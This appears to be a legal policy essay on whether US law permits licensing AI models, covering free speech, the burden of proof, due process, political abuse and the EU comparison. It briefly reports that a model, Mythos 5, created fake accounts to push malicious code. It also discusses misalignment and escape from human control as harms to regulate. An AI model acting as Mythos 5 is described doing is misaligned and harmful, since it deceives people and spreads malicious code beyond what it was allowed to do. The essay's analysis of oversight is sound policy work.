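Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold also compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to a newspaper's editing. Salib takes a middle position. He argues that outputs are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating, but that the First Amendment still gives them weaker protection because people use AI to speak and listen.

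The comparison with editing is weakest for misalignment. A misaligned model does things its developer didn't intend, so it's hard to call them editorial choices. A listener's rights don't depend on the developer's intent, but Mythos 5 wasn't informing anyone when it created fake accounts to push malicious code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar distinction in defence of a bill that would block a release unless the developer could certify that the model was safe enough. Such a bill restricts weights because of what they do, not what they express. That reasoning seems right for hacking or sabotage, but less convincing for a rule about what a model may tell people about viruses or elections.

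### What each view means for the burden

| If a court decides that the rule | The government must show | Who must persuade when a developer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't restrict speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim | The developer, as with drugs |
| Restricts speech, but not because of its content | A substantial link to an important aim | Probably the developer, if the criteria are neutral |
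| Restricts speech because of its content | A narrow rule that serves a compelling aim | The government, under *Freedman* |

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat some AI safety rules as neutral, because courts have upheld restrictions on code that breaks copy protection or helps people make untraceable guns. But according to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the Supreme Court relaxed *Freedman* in 2004 for licences that depend on "neutral and nondiscretionary criteria". An official who has to judge whether a new model is safe has a lot of discretion, so a safety licence may not qualify.

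The government could still win under the strictest test. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress ban training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a similar argument could work for models that help people make biological weapons, but that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. The government could therefore have to prove the danger of losing control of AI, which is the danger it is least able to prove.

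Mark and Scher describe approval as a system in which companies demonstrate safety, but they also advise lawmakers to make the government justify each refusal. A law could do both by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the agency to prove its case for refusing. How much this would weaken the agency depends on what it has to prove. After the first tests of Larch, the invented model, the agency would have won if it had to show only that the chance of misalignment was above 1%, rather than above 50%. After the second tests, reviewers disagreed about whether the chance was above 1%, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

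Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence for weights, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is probably the safest way to draft a law, since a court could strike down a law without those protections and leave no rule at all, but the government would lose cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave little room to regulate models with published weights.

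Safety requirements that apply at stages before release may be easier to defend. A company that uses a model only in its own work isn't offering it to the public, so a limit on internal use restricts little communication. Paradis would still apply the strictest test to rules about creating a language model.

### Why a licence needs a statute

Even if a licence doesn't restrict speech, an agency needs authority from Congress to require one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license AI models in general. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher think this law is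 for securing supplies, not for keeping software off the market.

A president can tell agencies how to use their powers but can't give them new ones. The June 2026 order cited no statute, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory licence that had no statutory basis. The president therefore couldn't have imposed licensing alone, even if the order hadn't disclaimed it. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic ten days later relied on separate powers over exports.

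Congress would also have to decide how quickly the agency could change its rules. Mark and Scher say White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and final review up to another 90. The total could reach 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt the agency from White House review and public comment. The exemption would help the agency keep up with new models, but outsiders would lose a chance to spot a biased or badly designed rule. Congress could instead let a change take effect immediately but expire unless the agency confirmed it after hearing comments.

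### Due process

The Constitution also requires *due process*, or fair procedures, when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would burden the government. Congress can still require applicants to prove safety, as it does in drug law.

Due process protects a developer more once it has a licence, because a licence can count as property while the hope of getting one usually doesn't. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether an uninsured driver might be liable for an accident before suspending the driver's licence. A developer would probably also be entitled to a hearing before it lost its licence. In an emergency the hearing could come afterwards, as it can when officials seize diseased food.

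Mark and Scher suggest licences that lapse unless the developer renews them, so that no developer is entitled to one indefinitely. But frequent renewals would give officials more chances to punish a company they disliked.

### Political abuse

A rule that makes developers prove safety is easier to abuse than one that makes the agency prove harm, because the agency can refuse approval without producing evidence against the company. It can almost always find a gap in the application, so it can disguise a grudge as a request for more tests.

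Officials could also use the power to control what models say. Paradis cites reports that Chinese officials audit models' training data and answers under rules that require AI to follow "socialist core values". An American agency could do this more subtly by treating political answers it disliked as signs of misalignment. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that regulating the documents in which developers set out their models' values would conflict with the First Amendment. Congress could reduce the danger by listing the harms the agency may consider, such as cyberattacks and escape from human control, and forbidding it to consider a model's opinions.

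The right to equal treatment would give a company little protection, because the government wins if it had any rational basis for treating the company differently from others, and a safety agency can usually offer one. In 2000 the Supreme Court did side with a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of land before it would connect her to the water supply, though it had asked others for only 15 feet.

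Rejecting a licensing law would not remove the danger either. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, points out that the government can already punish AI companies and that its power has few clear limits. In the summer of 2026, it held back two companies' models without a licensing law. A law that specified when officials could refuse a model might restrain them more than they are restrained now, but only if it also stopped them from using other powers for the same purpose. Officials can also pressure companies privately. The Cato Institute, where Londono works, suggests requiring officials to disclose their communications with AI companies, except for classified and private information.

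### Protecting large companies

Officials might also favour the leading developers. Just Security notes that the June order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a model early, and no limit on how long they keep their privileged access. The order also has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Within a day of the order, one law firm was urging companies to position themselves to become trusted partners.

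Even if the agency were impartial, its requirements would burden small companies more. If the required tests cost $50 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. To reduce this burden, the agency could run some tests itself, or let a company that builds on an approved model rely on the evidence from that model's approval, as reactor builders can with an approved design.

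### Procedures that limit officials

Drug and reactor law restrain officials mainly through procedure. Little of this is visible in the federal review of AI models.

| | Drugs | Reactors | Federal AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Yes | Yes, though not a number | No |
| Deadline | 180 days | 18 months | 30 days for early access, none known for a decision |
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes | None known |
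| Hearing | Yes, after a refusal | Yes, in contested cases | None known |
| Court review | Yes | Yes | None known |

The June order offers developers some protection. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government's access comes with safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. These safeguards could stop an official from leaking a model, but they could not stop an official from unfairly delaying its release.

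A developer could win its appeal after its model had become obsolete, so copying drug and reactor procedures would not be enough. Brennan saw the same problem with films, since an exhibitor who won too late might have missed the best time to show one. He pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books that provided for a hearing within a day and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end. Judges would need longer to understand evidence about a frontier model, but the FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit for a decision after a prompt request for a hearing seems closer to what developers need than a year-long reactor hearing.

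Even a fast appeal helps only if companies use it. A developer that expects to need the agency's approval again in three months may rather accept an unfair refusal than appeal it. If the agency published its reasons, that would help, because rivals, journalists and members of Congress could compare its decisions even if the developer stayed quiet.

### The European Union

European law would raise fewer objections to making developers prove safety. Companies in the EU already need authorisation to sell medicines, and they must justify using the most dangerous chemicals. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but expressly allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas, so developers would have a weaker case that it requires the government to prove harm. The EU would still need new legislation, because the AI Act lets developers release models without approval.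 Courts would ask whether the new rule was *proportionate*, meaning no stricter than its purpose required. A developer could argue that staged release or closer monitoring would be enough, and the EU would have to explain why these alternatives weren't.
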